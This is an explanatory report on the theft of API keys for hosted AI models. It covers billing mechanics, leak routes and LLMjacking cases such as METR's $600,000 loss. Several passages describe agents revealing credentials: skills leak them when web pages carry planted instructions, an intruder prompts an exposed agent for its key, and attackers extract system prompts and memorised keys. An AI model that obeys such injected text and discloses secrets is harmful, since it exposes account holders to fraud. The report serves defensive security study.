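# Why API keys and access to AI models are a different security risk from ordinary software secrets

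## What does an API key unlock when the service is an AI model?

An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service with each request to show which account it acts for. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program may make of another.) Developers have long used these keys to reach payment companies and cloud storage. They now also use them to reach AI models, because most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on computers owned by the company that developed the model or by a cloud company, and customers use them over the network. The provider is the company that runs the model and issues the key. The account holder is the developer or organisation that receives the key and is billed for its use.

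These keys leak, as database passwords and other ordinary software secrets do, and thieves use them. The account holder pays for the thief's use. The provider supplies the machines and the model, and may lose something of the model itself. The thief may also use the model to defraud or attack third parties. A remedy for one victim may not help the others. A refund, for example, repays the account holder but moves the cost to the provider.

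### One request, from the program to the model and back

A program might use one of Anthropic's Claude models to summarise customers' letters. For each letter, it sends a message over the web that names the model, sets a maximum length for the answer and contains the letter. The message also has a line headed "Authorization", which holds the API key. The program does not log in first, as a person does on a website. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Authentication* describes the key as a fixed secret sent with every request.

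Providers handle requests made with an API key in much the same way. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The provider's servers validate the key, find the account it belongs to, and check what that account may do and how much of its allowance is left. Only requests that pass these checks reach the machines that run the model. The servers then return the answer, either whole or in pieces as the model produces it, and record the usage against the account.

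Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists maximum numbers of requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Tokens are the units of text, often pieces of words, by which providers measure and bill model use. The lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A separate cap limits monthly spending to $500 for the smallest standard tier and $200,000 for the largest; customers on negotiated terms have no monthly cap. These limits apply to the whole organisation, though it can set lower ones for its parts. A thief therefore draws on the same allowance as the account holder's own programs and can exhaust it. Once spending reaches the cap, everyone's requests fail until the next month begins or the organisation obtains a higher limit.

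The next step is inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. The model does new calculations for every token, so customers are billed by the token. Tokens "represent the underlying cost to our systems", according to a description of Anthropic's service in the documentation for the software developer Glitch9's programming kit. The token count does not exactly match the visible text. Even an empty answer uses some output tokens, because the service parses the model's raw output before the customer sees it.

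The provider then charges the account. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets an organisation break down its usage by key, workspace and model, in intervals as short as a minute. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a similar arrangement, in which usage counts toward an organisation and a project within it. These records show which key the charges came from, but not who was using it.

An API key is a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a separate cryptographic key. Jones and Hardt (2012) set out this definition in an internet standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. Most requests to Amazon's cloud, AWS, instead carry a signature that the program computes from its secret, so the secret itself never crosses the network. AWS departed from this method for its keys to Bedrock, its service for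 hosted models, and has programs copy the key straight into the request. The security company Wiz, in *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, found this surprising. Signing protects against interception and careless logging, but not against a thief who copies the file that holds the signing secret.

Account holders can limit how useful a key is to someone who obtains it. Anthropic lets them set a key to expire, in as little as three hours, and restrict it to chosen network addresses. But they can also set the expiry date to "Never", and a key with that setting and no address restriction works for anyone who finds it, from anywhere, until somebody revokes (cancels) it. At OpenAI, revocation takes effect within a few seconds, but someone must first know that the key needs to be revoked.

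### Weights, computation and answers

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Together with the model's design and the software that runs it, they make up the model. The weights stay on the provider's machines. A request uses them but doesn't return them, so the holder of an ordinary API key can use a model for months without ever having a copy. Hou and colleagues assume this in their study of 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to models. The operators build requests, manage sessions and switch between accounts, none of which requires control over the model or the computers it runs on. Stealing the weights requires a different credential or a different kind of break-in.

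As long as a stolen API key works, the thief can use the provider's computation for their own work or sell it to someone else. Unlike most things stolen from computers, such as a customer list that stays in the database after it is copied, computation is used up, so the provider cannot sell the processor time that went to the thief's requests.

The model's answers leave the provider's machines and stay with whoever asked for them. They are valuable mostly for their content, such as a working program or a translated contract. They also carry some of what the model learned, so someone who collects enough of them can use them to train another model, which engineers call distillation.

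OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the security organisation's list of weaknesses in language-model software, groups interrupted service, drained budgets and copied model behaviour together because all three become possible when somebody can run the model without adequate limits. A stolen key fits this description well, since the same hundred thousand requests can run up a bill, crowd out the account holder's own programs and give the thief a set of training examples. But a paying customer could send those requests too, which affects how much of the harm should be attributed to the theft.

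### What other credentials reach

Several kinds of credential sit around a hosted model, and they open different doors.

- An inference key, the kind described so far, runs the models that its account may use and charges that account.
- An administrator key manages the organisation: at OpenAI it handles users, projects, API keys and rate limits, and cannot call a model.
- A cloud identity reaches whatever its permissions allow across a cloud company's services, with hosted models as one service among many, whereas a Bedrock API key, according to AWS, works with Bedrock alone.
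- A model-repository access token can download private models, weights included, and with write permission can alter them, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains for the site where many developers store and share models.
- A logged-in session reaches whatever its user can reach in an application, by means of a cookie or access token that the application keeps after sign-in.

These categories overlap. Anthropic's administrative interface also accepts a personal key, unless it is restricted to a single workspace, and the key acts with its owner's permissions. An administrator's leaked personal key may therefore give access to both the models and the organisation's settings. Keys that cannot run a model can still do the kind of harm that ordinary leaked secrets do. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns that some permissions expose the conversations and activity logs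 of a ChatGPT workspace, and Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* lists permissions to read and delete members' chats and files. Stealing a session can be as simple as copying a file, because OpenAI's coding tool Codex can store its login in a plain-text file, which OpenAI's *Authentication* tells users to treat like a password.

Inference keys also differ in what they unlock. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, ranks its keys to public models below those that show hidden reasoning (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer) and those that reach unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. Theft of a lower-ranked key can still be expensive. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's public-model keys and used up credits worth about $600,000.

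### The baseline: a database password and a payment key

Thieves were stealing credentials long before anyone sold access to language models, so any claim that model keys are different needs something to differ from. A database password and a payment key serve here. Five questions bring out what each theft amounts to:

1. What does one request yield?
2. Can the thief sell it?
3. What caps the loss?
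4. What does the thief keep after revocation?
5. Who bears the loss?

The 2024 break-ins at Snowflake, a company that hosts databases in the cloud, are a well-documented case of database password theft. A group that the security firm Mandiant labelled UNC5537 got into many customers' accounts using passwords that malware had collected earlier from infected computers. The accounts had no second login step, so a valid username and password were enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. About 80 percent of the accounts had had credentials exposed before, SecurityWeek reported, and the group used old passwords that nobody had replaced.

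Each request there returned stored records. The group offered them for sale on criminal forums and extorted the companies they came from. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the group's gains at more than $2 million. The group could take only the records that the stolen login could read. Changing the password would have stopped further copying but would not have recovered the records already taken. The loss fell on the companies and on the people whose details were in the records.

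A thief with a stolen payment key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and, on platforms that pay other businesses, change where the payouts go, according to an August 2026 notice from the payment company Stripe. The thief hardly needs a buyer, because the key can send money directly to an account the thief chooses. How much the thief can do depends on how the account holder set up the key. By default, a live secret key can make any request Stripe supports, but a restricted key can make only the requests its permissions allow. In one of Stripe's examples, a restricted key can only read data about disputed payments.

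Revocation works better here than for the database, but imperfectly. Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys* tells account holders to delete the key, which takes effect immediately, then refund the fraudulent charges and try to reverse the payouts. Reversals sometimes fail, and deleting the key can't undo the exposure of customer data the thief has already read. Under Stripe's terms, the account holder is responsible for the losses, including those on the accounts of other businesses connected to its platform.

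The thieves took records belonging to Snowflake's customers and money belonging to Stripe's customers, but not what makes either service valuable. Emptying a merchant's account, for example, doesn't help the thief build a payment company.

### The thesis and the case against it

This report tests the thesis that losing access to a model is a different kind of loss from losing an ordinary software secret. Each request consumes expensive computation, which the thief can use or resell, and returns text that carries part of the provider's own asset. Some credentials also give access to the weights or to versions of the model that the provider withholds from the public. If the thesis holds, the account holder is only one of the victims, and revoking the key stops the spending but leaves the thief with every answer and file already collected. A larger bill would not establish the thesis. At least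 one of the five questions, or some combination of them, must have an answer for model access that could not apply to the password or the payment key, however much money was at stake.

The rival view is that protecting model keys is ordinary secret management with higher stakes. Model keys are bearer credentials like many others, and the advice for protecting them is much the same as for payment keys. Anthropic tells developers to keep keys in a secrets manager, replace them periodically, set an expiry date and restrict network addresses. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* recommends a key management system, practising key replacement regularly and the same address restrictions. OpenAI also recommends a monthly spend limit. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers' models, recommends a credit limit on every key because a leaked key without one can be used to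 spend the whole balance and any automatic top-ups. Spend limits reflect the cost of computation, but customers have reason to want them on any cloud service that charges by use. Snowflake's customers also found that revoking a credential does not recover what was stolen with it, so that problem is not new either.

If a rival company can copy a model by questioning it, selling access already exposes the model, because the rival could open an account and pay for the answers. Someone with a stolen key gets the same answers as a paying customer, but the theft changes who pays and whose name is on the account. That difference arguably matters a good deal, because providers rely on both the name and the bill to notice and exclude customers they do not want. Some access is also not for sale to the public, such as METR's keys to unreleased models, and a thief who stole one of those would get something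 no ordinary customer could buy.

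## How do keys to AI models leak?

Most keys to AI models leak in the same ways as other secrets. A developer writes the key into a program and uploads the program to GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone can then read the key, and it stays in the project's history even if the developer deletes it from the latest version. AI development has added other ways for keys to leak, though several involve the same old mistakes in new settings.

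### Public code

GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, found about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub uploads in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Secrets for AI services rose 81 percent to 1,275,105, about 4.5 percent of the total. These growth rates imply that AI services' share was about 3.3 percent in 2024, and that they account for only about 8 percent of the overall increase, with ordinary secrets making up the rest.

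GitGuardian's software looks for strings in the format of a known service's keys, and uses machine learning to find secrets that have no fixed format. For formats that cause many false alarms, it counts a secret only if it classifies the first copy as valid. It counts keys in distinctive formats without this check, so the total includes keys that may never have worked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) says the same of vendors' counts in general, and adds that finding a key does not show that anyone misused it.

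Part of the 81 percent rise may also come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and it now counts some secrets towards a named service that it would once have filed as generic. It did rerun its records back to 2021 through a new filter for false alarms, which makes the years easier to compare. "AI services" is also a broad label that covers search tools and training software as well as hosted models. Leaks from this surrounding infrastructure grew about five times as fast as leaks of keys to the main model companies.

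Once a key is public, it often stays usable. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 percent of them still worked.

Coding assistants made the mistake more common for a while. GitGuardian found that in August 2025, uploads co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, exposed secrets at about 2.4 times the rate of uploads that people wrote alone. By December the two rates were about equal, at 13 secrets per 1,000 uploads. For much of the year the Claude Code uploads were also about twice as long, which may explain some of the gap.

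AI companies leak secrets on GitHub as well. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a 2025 survey, covered the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Of those on GitHub, 65 percent had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. Wiz searched places that most scanners skip, such as deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on the site. Another had exposed a Hugging Face access token that unlocked about 1,000 private models. Wiz did not survey a comparison group, so the survey can't show that AI companies are more careless than other software companies. Almost half of Wiz's warnings about leaks failed to reach the company or got no reply.

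Secrets also leak without appearing in public code. Among GitGuardian's business customers, 28 percent of incidents began in workplace tools such as Slack, where people paste keys to fix a problem quickly. Malware steals keys directly from computers. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages of shared JavaScript code and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked.

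### Phone apps

A phone app with an AI feature usually gets its answers from a hosted model. If the app contacts the provider directly, it has to contain the API key, and someone who inspects the app's traffic can read the key. Google therefore tells developers to keep the key on their own server, which passes users' requests to the model.

*Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well iPhone developers protect access to AI models. Testers recorded the traffic while using the AI features of 444 free apps, then sent the captured requests again with a harmless message. The request worked for 282 apps, or 64 percent.

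Only 54 of the 282 apps exposed the provider's key itself. In another 92, the developer had moved the key to a server, but the server accepted requests from anyone. The remaining 136 sent an access token that the researchers could reuse outside the app. Most of these developers had followed the standard advice to keep the key out of the app, but strangers could still use their model access.

The sample excluded apps that required payment to use their AI features. Half of the affected apps had 16 or fewer user ratings, although one had more than 2 million. The 64 percent figure therefore indicates the risk in free AI apps, many of which are obscure, but is a poor guide to the apps a typical iPhone user runs.

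Gao and colleagues told the developers and repeated the requests 90 days later. Their abstract describes 72 percent of the apps as still exploitable, but in their own breakdown the request still worked for only 66 apps, or 23 percent. The server now refused it for 78 apps, and the rest had gone offline, reached a usage limit or returned some other error. It is hard to tell how many of the 78 refusals were repairs, because 51 were for expired access tokens, which may simply have run out during the three months. Fifteen developers had revoked an exposed key.

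Some of the remaining weaknesses did not involve a key that could be revoked. In 31 of the 66 apps, the developer's server still accepted requests from anyone. In 30 others, the access token had no working expiry date, and one token was valid for 100 years.

Developers were putting cloud credentials into phone apps long before they added language models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found them in more than 1,000 Android apps. AI features give the makers of small apps a new reason to repeat the mistake, and sample code helps it spread. *LM-Scout* (2025), a study of Android apps, describes 22 keyboard apps with exposed keys, all built with a toolkit from the company Tappa. Tappa's sample code put the key directly in the app, and developers who copied it did not realise the key gave access to a language model.

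### Configuration files

Coding assistants keep settings in files where developers may not expect to find secrets. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code, the assistant can save the command, including any key in it, to a file inside the project. If the developer then publishes the project as a package, the package may include that file, as Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains.

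Lakera, a security company, scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), it found Claude Code's settings file in 428 packages and live credentials in 30 of those, or 7 percent. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all the packages scanned had live credentials in this file. Common scanning tools often miss these credentials because they are in saved commands instead of ordinary code.

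Other files connect an assistant to outside tools, such as databases and search engines, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 worked. Many belonged to ordinary services such as databases. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which show users how to write the key directly in the file. A file that never leaves the developer's computer can also be exposed. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Mac desktop app kept its configuration in a file that any other user of the computer could read.

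A malicious configuration file can also expose a user's key. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run commands and send the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker. The user only had to download and open the project. The researchers reported the flaws to Anthropic and worked with its security team.

Google's threat researchers say that credential thieves now search for the configuration files of AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The researchers also found a criminal server that held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys to AI services.

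### Gateways and hosting services

An organisation that uses models from several providers may run a gateway, software that holds its keys and sends each request to the right provider. A gateway can keep provider keys out of dozens of separate programs, but a thief who breaks into it may find them all.

Hive Security (2026), a blog summarising research from Google, reports that a criminal group tampered with four developer tools in eight days, including the gateway LiteLLM, and stole cloud credentials and AI keys. A gateway must use the keys to do its job, so tampered gateway software can read them even if the organisation has stored them carefully.

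Hosting services hold keys for many customers. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP connections. The flaw gave them a route to control more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the secrets of thousands of customers. In May 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised affected users to replace their keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that this does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

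Conventional companies also pool credentials. In October 2025 thieves copied 570 gigabytes of data from a code server used by consultants at Red Hat, a software company. The data included API keys and database passwords from the consultants' work, and the breach affected about 800 organisations. Gateways have the same weakness, but they also concentrate spending power, which a store of database passwords doesn't.

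### A public key that became a secret

For more than a decade, Google told developers that some of its API keys were not secrets. A key for Google Maps, for example, sits in the code of a web page, where any visitor can read it. Google used the key to identify which project to bill.

Leon showed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Truffle Security, February 2026) that a Google Maps key in a web page could become a credential for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Unless the developer had restricted it, a key worked for every service switched on in its project. If a colleague later switched on Gemini, the Maps key began to work there too, and Google did not warn the key's owner. A stranger who copied the key from the web page could then run Gemini at the project's expense and read files that the project had uploaded to it.

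Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. One was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before Gemini's API existed. The true number was probably higher, since the archive does not cover every website and a search of web pages misses keys in phone apps. The figure counts exposed keys, whether or not anyone stole them. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) provides some evidence of thefts, relaying developers' accounts of bills between $10,000 and $1 million.

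Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the keys were working as intended. Google reclassified the problem as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites, and then began to block exposed keys from using Gemini. Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, according to a Google notice. Google's documentation set September 2026 as the date for rejecting all keys of the old type. The new keys work only with Gemini by default, and each is tied to an identity whose permissions the account holder can control.

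The developers in this case followed Google's instructions when they published their keys. Scanning for new leaks would not have protected them, because the keys were harmless when they were published. The account holder would have had to recheck old keys whenever someone added a service to the project. Any sensitive service that accepted the same unrestricted keys, whether or not it involved AI, would have created the same problem.

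### Secrets that pass through a model

A language model can repeat text it has read, including passwords and keys. This matters most for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions such as running commands or sending messages. Developers extend agents with add-ons called skills, which combine written instructions with code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the sample for suspicious handling of credentials, then ran 3,156 skills on isolated systems stocked with fake credentials to see where the credentials went. After reviewing the results by hand, they concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1 percent of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were designed to leak them and 437 did so through carelessness.

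The most common careless fault was leftover debugging code. Programmers often make a program print its internal values while they look for an error. In ordinary software, the printed text goes to a screen or a log file. An agent's software collects it and adds it to the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes an answer. Anyone who can talk to the agent may then be able to get the credential by asking for it. This kind of exposure made up 1,007 of the 1,371 careless faults (73.5 percent), and 59 percent of all 1,708 faults, including those in the malicious skills. These figures cover all kinds of credentials, not only keys to AI models.

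Someone other than the agent's user can also ask for the credentials. Chen and colleagues also had the skills process outside text, such as a web page, that contained an instruction to reveal credentials. For 237 of the 437 careless skills, the leak appeared only or mainly in this test. The model receives the web page and the user's request as text in the same context, so it can mistake an instruction on the page for one from the user.

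An agent may also be able to read its own API key. The model doesn't need to see the key, because the surrounding program attaches it to each request. But the program often keeps the key in a file or setting on the same computer, where an agent with permission to run commands can read it. Biometric Update reports that the thief who took METR's key found an exposed control panel for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal the key. A visitor to a conventional website normally needs to find a programming flaw to get the server's settings, whereas an agent is meant to carry out plain-language requests, which often include reading files.

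AI agents can leak keys by posting them publicly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings that look like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The strings were identified by pattern matching, so some may be expired or invented. Developers also put keys in system prompts, the standing instructions that an application gives its model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports credentials or similar access details in 1.6 percent of the system prompts that its tests exposed. One popular travel app's system prompt contained a key for a mapping service.

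A model may also have learned a key during training, because the public code in its training data contains leaked secrets. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider who sees only a model's answers can recover such keys. They collected 500 valid keys, 100 from each of five companies, and further trained open models on code that contained keys from this collection. Their method recovered keys up to 57.1 percent more effectively than earlier methods.

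Because the researchers deliberately trained the test models on the keys, these controlled tests show how well the method finds known keys, but not how often commercial models memorise keys. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues recovered credentials from three deployed systems, including OpenAI's models and Claude Code. This shows that deployed systems can leak credentials, but three systems are too few to estimate how common such leaks are. Revoking a memorised key makes it useless to anyone who extracts it, but leaked keys last a long time on GitHub, which suggests that many account holders never revoke them.

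Leaks through a model's context or memory are new. Conventional software can expose a password through a bad permission or a careless log, but a language model can also reveal one in its reply to a stranger's plain-English request. The other routes would exist without language models, and AI development has mostly given developers more keys to handle and more places to leave them. The new leaks can also expose keys for other services. The travel app exposed a mapping key, and Zhao and colleagues' test keys included Stripe payment keys. An agent can give away a database password just as easily as the key to its own model, so any reason to treat model keys differently has to come from what a thief can do with them.

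## Why can one stolen key cost so much so quickly?

The bill for using a hosted model follows from a short formula:

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A call is one request to the model. Input tokens are the text the program sends, output tokens are the text the model writes back, and both counts are averages per call. Someone with a stolen key controls nearly everything in the formula except the provider's prices, including how many calls to make, how long to make them and, often, which of the provider's models to use.

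### Half a million calls in eight hours

On 2 November 2026, Google's threat researchers and Google-owned Mandiant published a report on LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one of their cases. A thief made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, about 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 a call.

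Two dollars is a lot for one answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At those prices, a call with 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $2:

- input: 150,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.20
- output: 20,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.80

The input in this example is about as long as a novel. Few people would type that much into a chat window, but a coding assistant can send it when working on a large program. A question and answer of 500 tokens each would cost 2.4 cents, and half a million such exchanges would cost $12,000. At these prices, a bill near $1 million takes a very large number of very long calls.

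Assistants often send the same material with every call, and Anthropic charges less for input it has kept from an earlier call, at $0.20 per million tokens. If all 150,000 input tokens in the example had been kept this way, the call would cost 83 cents.

The $2 average also depends on the calls and the charges covering the same eight hours. Help Net Security's account suggests that they do, but Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) gives the two figures in separate sentences. If some of the charges came from other calls, the true average was lower.

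Other victims' bills were much smaller per request. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, was billed about $18,400 for more than 60,000 requests, or about 31 cents each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. A developer who posted *Urgent* on Google's forum counted 1.65 million requests and a bill of $4,897, or 0.3 cents each. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bill. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) recorded nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in one LLMjacking campaign but didn't report the bill. At the per-request costs in the other cases, those two minutes could have cost anything from $600 to $400,000.

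### What sets the ceiling

Multiplying a provider's tokens-per-minute limits by its prices gives the highest possible spending rate. The table shows this rate for Claude Fable 5.2 under Anthropic's standard limits.

| Tier | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | Highest charge a minute | Monthly spending cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 100,000 | $8 | $500 | about 1 hour |
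| Build | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $24 | $1,000 | about 42 minutes |
| Scale | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $64 | $200,000 | about 52 hours |

These times assume that the thief uses the full allowance from the first minute. Spending would start more slowly than that, because Anthropic has ramp limits, which restrict how quickly an account's use can grow beyond its recent peak. But most classes of model have their own allowance, and input kept from earlier calls doesn't count towards it. A thief who used several models at once could spend faster than the table shows.

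The victim in the Google and Mandiant case lost about $2,100 a minute, more than 30 times the highest rate in the table. A limit on requests would not have helped, because 17 calls a second is only about 1,000 a minute, and even Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000. A $200,000 spending cap would have stopped the losses in less than two hours. The victim must have had far larger allowances than these, perhaps because it had negotiated them or because its provider set no comparable cap.

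Many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. They bill for usage afterward to avoid interrupting customers whose needs are hard to predict. In some of Unit 42's cases, the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim found and contained the theft. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of theft, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but its cases resemble Google's.

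*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the security company Sysdig, estimates that a thief could cost a victim just over $46,000 a day by using Anthropic's Claude 2.x, and more than $100,000 a day by using the newer Claude 3 Opus. The second figure is higher because Sysdig reckoned that newer models might cost two to three times as much. Both estimates assume heavy use all day, but the thefts Sysdig observed came in bursts. Of more than 85,000 requests it detected, 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July 2024.

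By 2026, actual charges had reached the estimated levels. Google and Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

A spending cap can also rise during a theft. Google's *Billing* lists monthly caps for Gemini of $250, $2,000 and then $20,000 to $100,000 or more, depending on the account's tier. Google moves accounts up a tier automatically as they spend more and get older. Davies had set a budget of 10 Australian dollars, but exceeding it only triggered an alert. His account began the night under the $2,000 cap. The attacker's spending took the account past the $1,000 needed for the next tier, so Google raised the cap to at least $20,000 during the attack.

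Account holders may also learn of the spending late. By the time Davies received the alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card. Another A$15,000 in charges came through while he was talking to Google's support staff. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, the spending caps customers can set on individual projects take effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for any usage in the meantime. At the pace of the November case, ten minutes would cost about $21,000. Google's graphs of total cost can take up to 24 hours to update, so an account holder who checks them during a theft may see nothing unusual.

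### Switching on services the victim had left off

A thief with an ordinary inference key has to work within the account's limits, but one with a cloud identity may be able to change those limits if the identity has broad enough permissions.

In several break-ins that Mandiant investigated, the intruders turned on AI services that had been off. One group tried to create extra keys and enable AI services in its victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to the Google report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

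CrowdStrike's two-minute burst also began with an account that could not yet use the models. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that in May 2026, an intruder with a stolen long-term key for a cloud identity tried to reach the models and failed, then obtained temporary credentials and raised the identity's permissions. The cloud company also required customers to submit a form describing their intended use, and SiliconANGLE reports that the intruder filled it in. Requests of varying length then went to several models, and CrowdStrike thought that many came from the intruder's own customers. The requests slowed only when the service began to throttle them.

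Other intruders have worked around limits or asked for higher ones. One kept creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud to avoid rate limits, and checked the billing page to see how much the victim owed. Another enabled a Gemini service and applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Unit 42 says thieves with a privileged developer's login can remove billing limits and disable usage alerts.

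In 2024, Sysdig saw intruders turn on models that had been switched off, and warned customers not to rely on switching models off for security. A company that has never used a hosted model can therefore receive a large bill for one, and is unlikely to have anyone watching its AI usage.

### Three weeks at METR

The March 2026 theft from METR was much slower. It shows how a large loss can build up when nobody notices.

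METR describes an incident in which a researcher was running AI agents on a personal computer rented from Amazon's cloud. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or other sensitive material, but the machine held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' control panel on the internet, behind a Google sign-in page. An AI assistant had written much of the panel's code, which contained a flaw that silently turned off the sign-in check. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the panel.

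METR suspects that the thief found the machine by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. After getting the API key from an agent, the thief added their own login key to the machine so they could return. They used up $600,000 in credits over three weeks.

That averages about $29,000 a day, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the November case. At this lower rate, a theft discovered on the first evening would have been a minor incident.

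METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. First, its staff were used to running huge experiments and to seeing frequent rate-limit errors, especially when working with unreleased models. Many of those errors did not reflect heavy use, so more of them did not seem alarming. Second, METR's internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit a rate limit. Third, the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have raised questions. METR also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

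Eventually staff realised that the extra usage was not coming from any evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's machine. METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and wiped the laptop. Its investigation found no sign that the thief had taken anything beyond the one key. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

The first two reasons could apply to any organisation whose normal use is heavy and irregular. A small team can spot a theft more easily, at least once the figures arrive. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a team whose costs went from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours, which the developers called obvious abuse.

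### List price, cash and computation

Reports of these thefts usually value the stolen usage at list price, which can differ greatly from the cash the account holder loses and from what the provider spends to run the model.

METR lost almost no cash because it had not paid for the credits. The $600,000 was their commercial value, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. Davies, by contrast, was billed real money, and payments were charged to his card. Google then appears to have waived the bill, and his bank returned the money. But providers decide whether to waive a charge, and Unit 42 says most victims have little hope of recovering what they paid. It warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

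Even a figure at list price may be wrong. Sysdig obtained the usage record of a proxy, a program that passed requests to models through stolen accounts. The record listed 866 million Claude Opus tokens at $12,984. The true value was higher, because the proxy's software priced every token as input and output tokens cost more.

The provider's cost is harder to establish, but prices give a rough upper limit. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with limited availability. It charges half as much for batch processing, in which the customer lets Anthropic choose when to run the work. Unless Anthropic sells batch processing at a loss, it spends no more than half the standard price to run the model when it can choose the time.

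If a provider waives a $1 million bill, its real loss is the cost of the computation plus any sales it missed because its machines were busy, since the thief would probably never have paid the bill. The computation might cost little more than the electricity if the machines would otherwise have been idle. When computing capacity is scarce, the thief's requests may displace a paying customer's.

### Cryptocurrency mining and text messages

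Thieves were running up cloud bills long before hosted language models existed. In cryptojacking, a thief uses a victim's machines to mine cryptocurrency, earning new coins by doing enormous numbers of calculations. With a stolen cloud credential, the thief can rent machines on the victim's account and keep the coins. The victim pays the hourly price of every machine for as long as it runs. As with a hosted model, the thief decides how much to use, up to the limits on the victim's account.

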